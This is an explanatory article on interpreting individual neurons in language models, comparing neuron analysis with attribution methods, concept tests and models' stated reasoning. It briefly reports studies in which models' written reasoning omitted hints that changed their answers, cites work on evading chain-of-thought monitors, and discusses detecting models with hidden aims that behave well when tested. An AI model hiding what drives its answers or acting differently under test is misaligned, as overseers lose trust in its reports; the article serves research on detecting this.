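# Neurons in Language Models and Explainable AI: What Internal Units Reveal

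## Neurons in a language model and what it means to interpret one

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Much of it studies systems from the outside, by relating their inputs to their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability instead explains a model's behaviour through its internal units and the connections between them. In a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the most obvious internal unit is the neuron, a small calculation named after the nerve cell it loosely resembles. A neuron outputs one number for each piece of text the model processes. Interpreting a neuron means finding out what that number represents and how it affects the model's behaviour.

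Many neurons respond to things that appear to have nothing in common, and for some years much of the field looked for other units to interpret. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the American startup Goodfire, argued that most neurons do have one main function. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he put the share at about 70% in a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. The significance of this figure depends on what a neuron computes and on how strict the criteria are for saying that it means something.

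### From a token to a neuron

A language model receives text as tokens, which are strings of characters that may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments with no clear meaning. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector for each number. A vector is a list of values fixed during training, and in GPT-2 XL each one has 1,600 entries.

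That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer of the model reads from and adds to. Today's language models are mostly transformers, a design in which each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. Keller and Eisenmann's example is "bat", whose vector may begin with features of both the animal and the sport and lose the animal ones if "baseball" stands earlier in the text. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

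h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k from 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the starting vector, and the other terms are the vectors added by each attention part and each MLP layer. Layers can only add to the stream, so to remove something, a layer has to add a vector that points the opposite way. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which is its prediction of the next token.

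The neurons are inside the MLP layer. Each has a list of input weights w, a single number b called the bias, and a list of output weights v. If x is the residual vector at some token, the neuron computes its activation a and adds a multiple of v to the stream:

a = GELU(w·x + b)

addition to the residual stream = a × v

The product w·x multiplies each entry of w by the matching entry of x and sums the results, so it is large when x points the way w does. GELU is a fixed function that multiplies its input z by the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged, and large negative ones come out close to zero. So w determines which inputs activate the neuron strongly, and the vector the neuron adds to the layer's output is a multiple of v. The MLP layer's output is the sum of these vectors over all its neurons, plus a constant vector.

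A three-dimensional example shows how this works, leaving out the rescaling that real models apply to x before the MLP layer. Suppose a neuron has w = (2, −1, 0), b = −1 and v = (0, 0.5, −1), and a token's residual vector is x = (1.5, −0.5, 2). Then w·x = 3 + 0.5 + 0 = 3.5, the bias reduces this to 2.5, and GELU(2.5) is about 2.48. The neuron therefore adds (0, 1.24, −2.48), and the stream becomes (1.5, 0.74, −0.48). At another token, with x = (−0.5, 1, 2), w·x + b is −3, the activation is about −0.004, and the neuron adds almost nothing. Because the third entry of w is zero, the third entry of x doesn't affect the neuron's activation, yet the neuron writes most strongly along that axis. Explaining what makes a neuron fire therefore doesn't settle what the neuron does.

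GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. OpenAI released a machine-written description of every one alongside its paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Each neuron produces a number, called its activation, at each token, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields about 307 million activations. Frontier models have millions of neurons.

### Gated neurons and their two poles

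Newer models, among them Llama, Gemma and OLMo, use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights where the older kind has one. In the common variant the activation is

a = Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x)

Swish multiplies its input by a value between 0 and 1 that grows with the input, and its curve looks much like GELU's. The second factor has no activation function applied to it, so it can take any value, positive or negative.

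With the first residual vector from the example, x = (1.5, −0.5, 2), and weights w_gate = (2, −1, 0) and w_in = (0, 1, 1), the gate sum is 3.5, which Swish turns into about 3.40. The other sum is 1.5, so the activation is about 5.10. If the third entry of x changes from 2 to −2, the gate value stays at 3.40 because the gate's weight on that entry is 0, but the other sum falls to −2.5 and the activation becomes −8.49. With the same output weights v as before, the neuron adds (0, 2.55, −5.10) to the stream in the first case and (0, −4.25, 8.49) in the second. It can therefore push the stream strongly in opposite directions for different kinds of input. A GELU neuron could not do this, since GELU never returns less than about −0.17.

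For this reason, it makes sense to interpret the positive and negative sides of a gated neuron separately, as two neuron poles. Cammarata's essay, as excerpted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a recent open model, have one main function. Counting poles rather than neurons affects this figure, because a neuron that fired positively on French and negatively on computer code would count as two poles with one main function each, even though the whole neuron responds to two unrelated things. The distinction hardly matters for GPT-2 XL, because its neurons have almost no negative side.

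There is some evidence that negative activations have a function of their own. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) studies neurons whose activations distinguish one natural language from the others. Older methods look for neurons that are positive only on the target language. The paper instead compares whole distributions of activations and reports that 63–72% of the neurons specific to English have a negative mean on English text, so counting positive activations would miss them. According to the paper, the positive neurons are responsible for producing English, while the negative ones switch the model from an English context into another language. A negative mean need not be large, so this does not show that every neuron is strongly active in both directions, but it is a good reason not to discard negative activations in advance.

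Gated neurons can also be studied through their weights. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) classifies them by the angle between their input weights, w_in, and their output weights. When the gate is open, a neuron adds to the input's component along w_in if the two sets of weights point the same way, and subtracts from it if they point in opposite ways. This is true whether that component is positive or negative, because the activation changes sign with it. Across 12 models, the typical neuron adds in the early layers and subtracts in the last layers.

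### Why single neurons are a candidate at all

Nothing so far explains why a single neuron should mean anything on its own. A layer's activity is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and any set of axes can be used to describe a point. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a network that encodes three concepts with one set of coordinates could encode them with quite different coordinates and behave identically from the outside, so there is no particular reason to expect a concept to line up with a single neuron.

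The objection is largely right for the residual stream. Suppose we replace every residual vector x with Rx, where R is a rotation, and every w and v in the model with Rw and Rv. Rotations preserve dot products, so (Rw)·(Rx) equals w·x and every neuron has the same activation as before. If we also change the attention weights and the final read-out to match, the model gives the same answers (setting normalisation aside), but each coordinate of the stream now holds a different mixture.

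The trick fails between the neurons of an MLP layer. If two neurons have inputs of 1 and −1, and the curve is ReLU, a simpler relative of GELU that replaces negative numbers with zero, the result is (1, 0). Rotating the pair (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The curve acts on each neuron separately, so the result depends on the axes. Barez and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. It is the main reason to take neurons seriously, because the model's own arithmetic singles them out. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* concedes that GELU concentrates meaning in single neurons to some extent, but not enough to give each neuron only one meaning.

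Barez and colleagues, by contrast, describe the residual stream as a space in which no operation favours any axis. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 language models from six families in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They recorded the residual activations of two models on the same 627 sentences and matched each coordinate of one model with the best-correlated coordinate of the other. They measured how well the matched coordinates agreed on held-out sentences, then rotated one model's axes at random and repeated the matching. A rotation preserves all distances between activations, so if the original axes were arbitrary, the agreement should not change.

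The correlation fell slightly in every comparison, from an average of 0.27 with the original axes to 0.25 after a full random rotation. The same happened when de Varda and colleagues matched single coordinates with linguistic properties such as grammatical well-formedness or how pleasant people find a word's meaning. However, a rotation they optimised for the purpose did far better than the original axes. They conclude that the residual axes are partially canonical, meaning that they are not arbitrary but don't provide a ready-made list of meanings either. The original axes' advantage over random rotations was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training. One possible cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately. Another is the MLP neurons, which may pass some of their tuning on to the coordinates they write to.

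In practice, then, the two spaces differ only in degree, even though the algebra separates them sharply. De Varda and colleagues also caution that a privileged axis need not have a single meaning, which applies equally to MLP neurons. The argument from the curve is a good reason to examine neurons, but it doesn't guarantee what researchers will find.

### An older dispute about single cells

Neuroscientists argued over the same question long before language models existed. The "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical nerve cell that fires only when a person sees or thinks of their grandmother. The name comes from a story that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969, and people have mostly used it to mock the idea. A brain that worked this way would need a separate cell for every person and thing it could recognise, and the death of one cell could leave someone unable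 to recognise their grandmother.

The evidence has always been mixed. De Varda and colleagues cite cells in the visual cortex that Hubel and Wiesel found to be tuned to edges of a particular orientation, and cells in the human medial temporal lobe, recorded by Quiroga and colleagues in 2005, that fire for one particular person or object across different formats. The medial temporal lobe cells come closest to grandmother cells, but a recording session can test only a limited set of pictures, so nobody knows what else those cells would have responded to. By contrast, many cells in the frontal lobes of macaques respond to several aspects of a task at once, and their tuning changes with the context.

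Computer scientists took up the opposing view in the 1980s, calling it distributed representation. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed networks in which a concept is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. Hinton showed in the same year that a network could learn such patterns by itself. He trained one on two family trees, and its hidden units came to encode properties such as a person's nationality or generation. This result doesn't fit either view neatly. The network represented each person across several units, but some individual units stood for a property one could name, so whether a code counts as distributed depends on which concepts one considers.

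### Concepts, features and meanings

Here, a concept is a property of the input or of the model's task that someone can state and test for, whether or not people already have a word for it. Barez and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any distinct and reusable unit of information, including some that may have no natural description in human language. A feature is a unit of information that the model represents, and researchers often take it to be a direction in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predicts the presence of the concept and that changing the feature changes the related behaviour. A feature may align with a single neuron's axis or involve thousands of neurons.

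A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several that seem unrelated. Which label applies can depend on how the observer groups concepts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic to someone who sorts by mammals but polysemantic to someone who sorts by species. Much of Cammarata's argument relies on regrouping concepts in this way. According to Hindustan Times, he re-examined a neuron in an image model that was notorious for responding to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, and decided that it detects pointed shapes.

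Any two things fit under some broader heading, so a redescription is informative only to the extent that it rules things out. This one does rule some things out. The neuron also fires for cats' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

Polysemanticity is also an observation, not an explanation, as the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* rightly emphasizes. Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by overlapping them, is one of several proposed causes.

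### Four claims about one neuron

Barez and colleagues would accept that a neuron corresponds to the concept of blue if it had a large positive activation wherever the text contains the word "blue", stayed near zero elsewhere, and shifted the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone manipulated it. This description combines three claims, and people often add a fourth without noticing, that the neuron is the unit with which the model computes. Any one of these claims can be true of a neuron when the others are false.

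The claim that the neuron fires on blue is the easiest to support. A researcher runs text through the model and looks at the passages where the neuron's activation is highest. A set of passages labelled for the concept is a better test because it also shows where blue is mentioned and the neuron does not fire.

To show that the neuron fires only on blue, one has to check everything else, which is surprisingly hard when the concept is rare. Suppose "blue" is one token in a thousand, and the neuron fires on every instance of it but also on half a percent of all other tokens. In a million tokens, it fires 1,000 times on "blue" and 4,995 times on other tokens, so about five in six firings are unrelated to the word. If those firings are weaker, the list of top examples might still show only blue. Two people with the same data could also disagree about whether the neuron fires only on blue, because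 they might ignore activations below different thresholds. Thezvi's summary of Cammarata's claim allows for small offshoots and some use of low-level activations.

Observing a neuron's activations cannot show that it causes behaviour related to blue. To test that, a researcher has to set the activation to zero (ablation) or force it up or down (steering), and then measure the output. The neuron might detect blue perfectly but have no effect because nothing later in the model uses its output. Conversely, a neuron that fires at the end of "the colour of a clear sky is" may make the model more likely to output "blue" even though the word does not appear in the input. Finding no effect from ablation is also hard to interpret, since other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if interventions on it affect behaviour associated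 with two concepts it responds to. Under a looser definition, it only has to fire on both. A published share of polysemantic neurons therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

Studying one neuron cannot settle whether neurons are the model's units of computation, because that depends on how they compare with other candidate units: directions that span multiple neurons, groups of neurons, and the units extracted by a separately trained network such as a sparse autoencoder. Researchers can make the comparison by describing the same behaviour in each set of units and checking which description is smaller and which reproduces the behaviour more faithfully. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, meaning that a description in neurons need not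 involve more units. If that holds up, neurons have the advantage of belonging to the model itself, whereas an extracted unit may be partly a product of the extraction.

Other results support interpreting neurons in groups. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched for small sets of neurons that support a common computation, without choosing the behaviours beforehand, and found reusable sets for at least some behaviours. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) studied recurring patterns of situation, such as the tipping point, which appears in texts on both ecology and thermodynamics. Few neurons responded to pattern alone, topic alone or language alone, but the set of active neurons distinguished pattern from topic.

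Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, raises a related worry in the Hindustan Times article. A neuron that responds to pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with one that represents socks. A complete and correct list of what each neuron responds to could still omit this combined effect.

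## How neuron analysis compares with other explainable-AI methods

Most explanations of AI decisions don't mention neurons. Suppose a language model receives the words "The capital of Texas is" and predicts "Austin". To explain the prediction, someone could score each word of the prompt, find similar sentences in the training data, ask the model to justify its answer, or describe the internal units that were active. These explainable-AI methods answer different questions, and experiments have shown that some are poor guides to what a model computes.

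### Models simple enough to read

The simplest option is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. For example, a table could predict the word after "capital of Texas is" by recording which words followed that phrase in a large collection of text. If the table lists "Austin" in 97 cases out of 100, that row is the whole computation, and the user can read it. Short lists of if-then rules and linear formulas with few terms have the same advantage. However, the table can't complete "the capital of the state that contains Dallas is" unless that phrase appears in the collection.

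Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin objects to the usual practice, in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare, of attaching an explanation to a complicated model. Such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation can even match the model's predictions and still misdescribe how it makes them. For example, a model might predict re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the datasets Rudin studied, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the model never uses race.

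Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. She reports that three rules about age and the number of past crimes predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS does. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge could see that omission at once if the formula were public.

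Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the model helped much more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data.

This argument is convincing for tables with meaningful columns, and Rudin's claim about accuracy is mainly about such data. But no known short list of rules can write an essay, so people who want to understand a language model have to explain a complicated one. Keller and Eisenmann take Rudin's argument seriously but call mechanistic interpretability indispensable for this purpose. Her objection still applies to it, since a description such as "this neuron responds to blue" is also an approximation. But the neuron is a real part of the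 model, so a researcher can test the description by changing the neuron's activation and checking whether the description predicts the result. The explanation in the re-arrest example can't be tested this way because the model has no race input to change.

### Scores for the words in the prompt

Attribution methods score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced one of the best known, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME can explain any classifier because it only needs to run the classifier. For the Texas prompt, LIME would create many copies with different words missing, record the probability of "Austin" for each, and fit a linear formula to the results. Copies closer to the original count for more, and a penalty keeps the formula simple. The user receives the coefficients, typically as a bar chart, probably with long bars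 for "Texas" and "capital" and a very short one for "the".

*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a model that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 92.4% accuracy. LIME's scores showed that, despite this high accuracy, the model relied on quirks of the dataset and would have failed on other texts about the same subjects.

LIME's results depend on how it weights the nearby copies, and its designers chose those weights by rule of thumb. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed a more principled method, SHAP. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The idea is to add the words one at a time, note how much each one changes the prediction, and average those changes over every possible order.

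For a small example, assume that only "capital" and "Texas" matter. The probability of "Austin" is 0 without either word, 0.02 with "capital" alone, 0.10 with "Texas" alone and 0.90 with both. If "capital" comes first, it adds 0.02 and "Texas" adds 0.88. If "Texas" comes first, it adds 0.10 and "capital" adds 0.80. The averages are:

capital: (0.02 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.41

Texas: (0.88 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.49

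Together they make 0.90, the whole rise in probability. For n words, the score of word i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of the other words, |S| is the number of words in it, and f(S) is the prediction when the model has only those words. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. Lundberg and Lee prove that these are the only additive scores that meet three conditions: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The exact calculation needs 32 subsets for five words but over a million for 20, so in practice SHAP approximates it. SHAP also needs a definition of the model's prediction when a word is missing, and uses an average over what could have stood there.

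Integrated gradients works with slopes instead of missing words. The gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, which makes it a natural score, but it can be zero for an input that clearly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Their solution is to choose a neutral baseline and add up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input:

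IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

In this formula, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, F is the model's output, and α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. For text, the baseline can be a vector of zeros in place of each word's vector. Each number in a word's vector gets its own score, and the user usually sees the sum of these scores for each word. As with SHAP, all the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Work on "knowledge neurons" applies the same formula to neurons.

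Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on a simple function such as F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it the full score of 1 and gives x₂ a score of 0. The Shapley calculation changes one number at a time. The first change has no effect because the other number is still zero, and the second adds 1. Averaging over both orders gives each number a score of 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

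### How well the scores track the model

Attributions are hard to verify because there is no correct answer to compare them with. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether attributions depend on the model at all. They used image classifiers, where the attribution scores form a saliency map highlighting the important pixels. In one test they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. In another they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a model until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A method that explains what a model has learned should produce quite different maps for these models than for one trained normally.

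Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map however many weights Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without any trained model. Results for integrated gradients were mixed. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost at once. The outline probably remained because the formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, so with a black image as the baseline, the input image is a factor in the map.

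*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these checks depend on the task. If a photo contains only one object, almost any map will highlight it. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. The checks can show that a map ignores the model on a particular task, but they are a weak basis for ranking methods, and a map that passes isn't necessarily correct. The same kind of control works for internal units, as in de Varda and colleagues' comparison with untrained models.

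A more serious problem is how people use the scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with any complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, people can't generally infer from a feature's score how the output would respond if that feature changed a little. The paper calls a method linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

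A loan model with a single feature shows the difficulty. The feature and the output are both 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so completeness fixes the feature's score at 1. If the model is f(x) = x, a small increase in the feature improves the applicant's chances. If the output instead rises as 3x until x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − x, the score is still 1, but a small increase in the feature reduces the applicant's chances.

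Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build such pairs for any two local behaviours that a user might want to distinguish. In the worst case, a test based on the scores does no better than random guessing. Real models might not match this worst case, so they also trained 10 networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance at finding both which way to change a feature and which features the output was sensitive to. On tabular data, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) could do better. On images, every method was close to chance. The proof assumes features that vary over a range, such as income, so it does not directly cover features such as whether a word is present, though it is relevant to the numbers in a word's vector.

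Defenders of attribution can correctly reply that it answers a narrower question. A Shapley value is a feature's share of the gap between a prediction and a baseline, and it isn't defined as a forecast of what happens when an input changes. Sometimes that share is what people need, for instance when an insurer has to itemise a premium. But people often use the scores as forecasts. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results, which doesn't follow. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then answering it directly, by running the model many times with the feature changed.

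Scores for neurons should have the same weakness. The later layers are a function of the neurons' activations, so a complete and linear score for a neuron may not predict what happens when someone changes that neuron. Ablating the neuron tests the effect directly.

### Examples, changed prompts and concepts

Some methods explain a prediction with other examples. They might return training sentences such as "Austin, the capital of Texas", either because these resemble the prompt or because the model would have been less likely to predict "Austin" if it hadn't been trained on them. A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that leads to a different output. For example, the model predicts "Columbus" when "Ohio" replaces "Texas", which anyone can check by running the new prompt. The changed answer shows that the prediction depends on the state, but not how the model gets from a state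 to its capital.

Other methods test for concepts. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures whether a concept chosen by the user matters to a prediction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a user who wants to know whether the concept "woman" affects how an image classifier recognises doctors.

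For the Texas prompt, a researcher could collect passages about Texas and passages about other things, record a layer's activations on both, and train a linear classifier to separate them. The concept vector is the direction in which the classifier becomes more confident that a passage is about Texas. The researcher then calculates how much the score for "Austin" rises when the activations move slightly in that direction, and averages this over many prompts for which the model predicts "Austin". *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on attacks against such tools, describes a statistical comparison with random examples to check that the effect isn't due to chance. The researcher learns whether the Texas concept mattered, and whether it mattered more than another concept, such as cities.

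Like neuron analysis, TCAV uses a model's internal activations, but it starts from a concept and finds a direction for it, whereas neuron analysis usually starts from a unit and looks for its concept. Neuron analysis can therefore find concepts that nobody thought to test for, which TCAV can't, but it also leaves researchers with many neurons they can't label.

### The model's own explanation

A language model can also explain its answers in words. If someone asks why it answered "Austin", it might reply that Austin is the seat of the state government. That justifies the answer without describing how the model arrived at it. Reasoning that a model writes out before answering is a more promising explanation, since the model computes its answer partly from that text.

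Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

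*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, compares a model's explanation of its answer with its internal computation more directly. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along parallel paths, including one that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one.

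Written reasoning can still be informative. These experiments are a hard test of it because a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that the text is much more informative when the task is too difficult to do without it. A model can complete "The capital of Texas is" without written steps, so there is little reason to expect an explanation of that answer to match the computation.

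### What the internal units add

For the Texas prompt, neuron analysis would identify the neurons that contributed to "Austin", describe what each one responds to, and ideally measure the drop in probability after ablating them. The benefit is clearer with a less direct prompt. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. By tracing how internal features influenced one another, the researchers found that the model went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The features were patterns across many neurons, not single ones. An attribution method could score "Dallas" and "capital" in this prompt, but not "Texas", because the prompt doesn't contain that word.

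Attribution methods ignore intermediate steps by design. Sundararajan and colleagues require implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input must receive the same attributions, whatever happens inside them. SHAP also satisfies this requirement, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). Suppose two models are asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One identifies Texas and then Austin, while the other has memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. If their outputs never differed, integrated gradients would give them identical scores. Yet if someone edited both models to treat Houston as the capital of Texas, only the first would change its answer about Dallas.

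Finding such differences takes more work. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, note that input attribution generally needs one forward and one backward pass, while mechanistic methods may involve training an extra network or testing every component. Among the limitations of mechanistic methods, they also list poor performance on data unlike the data studied. The Dallas experiment required a lot of manual labelling. Keller and Eisenmann point out that the technique works only for some types of prompts.

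Explainable-AI methods differ in whether they explain one decision or the whole model, whether the explanation is built into the model or produced afterward, and whether they relate inputs to outputs or describe the internal computation.

| Method | One decision or whole model | Built in or after the fact | Input-output or internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models | Both | Built in | Both |
| LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients | One decision | After | Input-output |
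| Similar examples | One decision | Usually after | Usually input-output |
| Counterfactuals | One decision | After | Input-output |
| TCAV | A class of decisions | After | Internal direction to output |
| Stated reasoning | One decision | Before or after the answer | More output, which may or may not match the computation |
| Neuron analysis | Both | Usually after | Internal |

Neuron analysis can explain one decision by listing the neurons behind it, or help explain the whole model by describing what a neuron does across many texts. Researchers normally do it after training. An exception is SoLU, an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret by making those in a layer compete, so that fewer respond at once. Keller and Eisenmann note that few models use it. Although neuron analysis looks inside the model, a list of texts on which a neuron fires only relates the input to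 the neuron.

### A branch of explainable AI or a separate field

Researchers disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability belongs to the older field of interpretability research. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the confusion to mechanistic interpretability's history. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which were attracting more scepticism. Most of that work was on images. By then, language researchers had been studying individual neurons and other internal parts of models for years, and had run a popular workshop on the subject since 2018.

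When the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, a separate community formed around their work. Many members came from outside the field because they worried about the risks of AI, and they published mostly on blogs and forums. Researchers in the older community complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing methods.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, people use "mechanistic" in four ways. The narrow technical meaning covers only research that identifies causes inside a model, and the broad one covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to work by the newer community, or to interpretability research in general. Collecting the texts that activate a neuron is mechanistic only in the broad technical sense, while ablating the neuron to explain an output meets the narrow definition. Some researchers also want to require a complete causal path from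 input to output, which would exclude most of the early mechanistic work.

Mechanistic methods overlap with other explainable-AI methods. Mechanistic researchers now use gradient-based attribution, which Olah wanted to set his work apart from. Keller and Eisenmann treat neuron analysis and circuits as explainable AI, whereas Cirillo and colleagues contrast mechanistic with "traditional" interpretability. Keller and Eisenmann's classification makes more sense, because mechanistic and traditional researchers both try to make a model's behaviour understandable and have to show that their explanations are faithful.

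The social divide makes it easier to overlook known mistakes. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early probes, simple classifiers that predict properties from a model's activations, appeared to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. Researchers responded by adding baselines and limiting the probes' complexity, and studies of neurons need similar controls.

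## What transparency research is for

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. For instance, a bank can measure how often a loan model predicts repayment correctly, but it can't list in advance every way the model might be unfair. More data wouldn't solve this problem, because nobody has defined what to measure. Many AI systems need no explanation, such as software that sorts mail by postal code or keeps aircraft from colliding, because their mistakes do little harm or because people have studied them thoroughly enough to trust them.

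People want explanations for different purposes because what they can't specify varies from case to case. An explanation that serves one purpose well can be useless for another.

### Five purposes and what counts as success

An applicant refused a loan needs an explanation they can act on. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, sets two conditions. The explanation must make claims that could turn out to be false, and the applicant must have a way to challenge those claims and get the decision changed. "Our records show two missed payments" meets the first condition, and it meets the second if the bank will correct its records and reconsider. "Our system considered many factors" meets neither, even if the applicant finds it satisfying.

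Developers want explanations for debugging, especially for faults that ordinary tests miss. Lipton describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and assigned a lower risk to those who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because doctors treated these patients more aggressively and more of them survived. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given patients with asthma less care. Testing the model on more records of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the fault, since its predictions were correct. Debugging succeeds when developers find the cause of such a fault and remove it without creating new ones.

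When transparency research aims at scientific understanding, the test is prediction. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. One of their examples is a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12, but the model had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a pattern down into waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect. By this definition, an account of the method succeeds if it predicts the model's answers, including its mistakes, on sums that the researchers didn't use to work it out.

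Detecting deception or hidden aims is harder to test because a model with an aim its developers didn't intend might behave well whenever it could tell that they were testing it. A detection method has to find such aims without raising too many false alarms. Ideally it would also justify the claim that no such aim exists, which sampling neurons can't do. Suppose researchers examined 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL, the number in Cammarata's sample, and found none involved in deception. They could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.6% of the model's 307,200 neurons, or roughly 1,800, were involved. So even if most neurons have one main function, sampling them reveals little about whether a model is safe.

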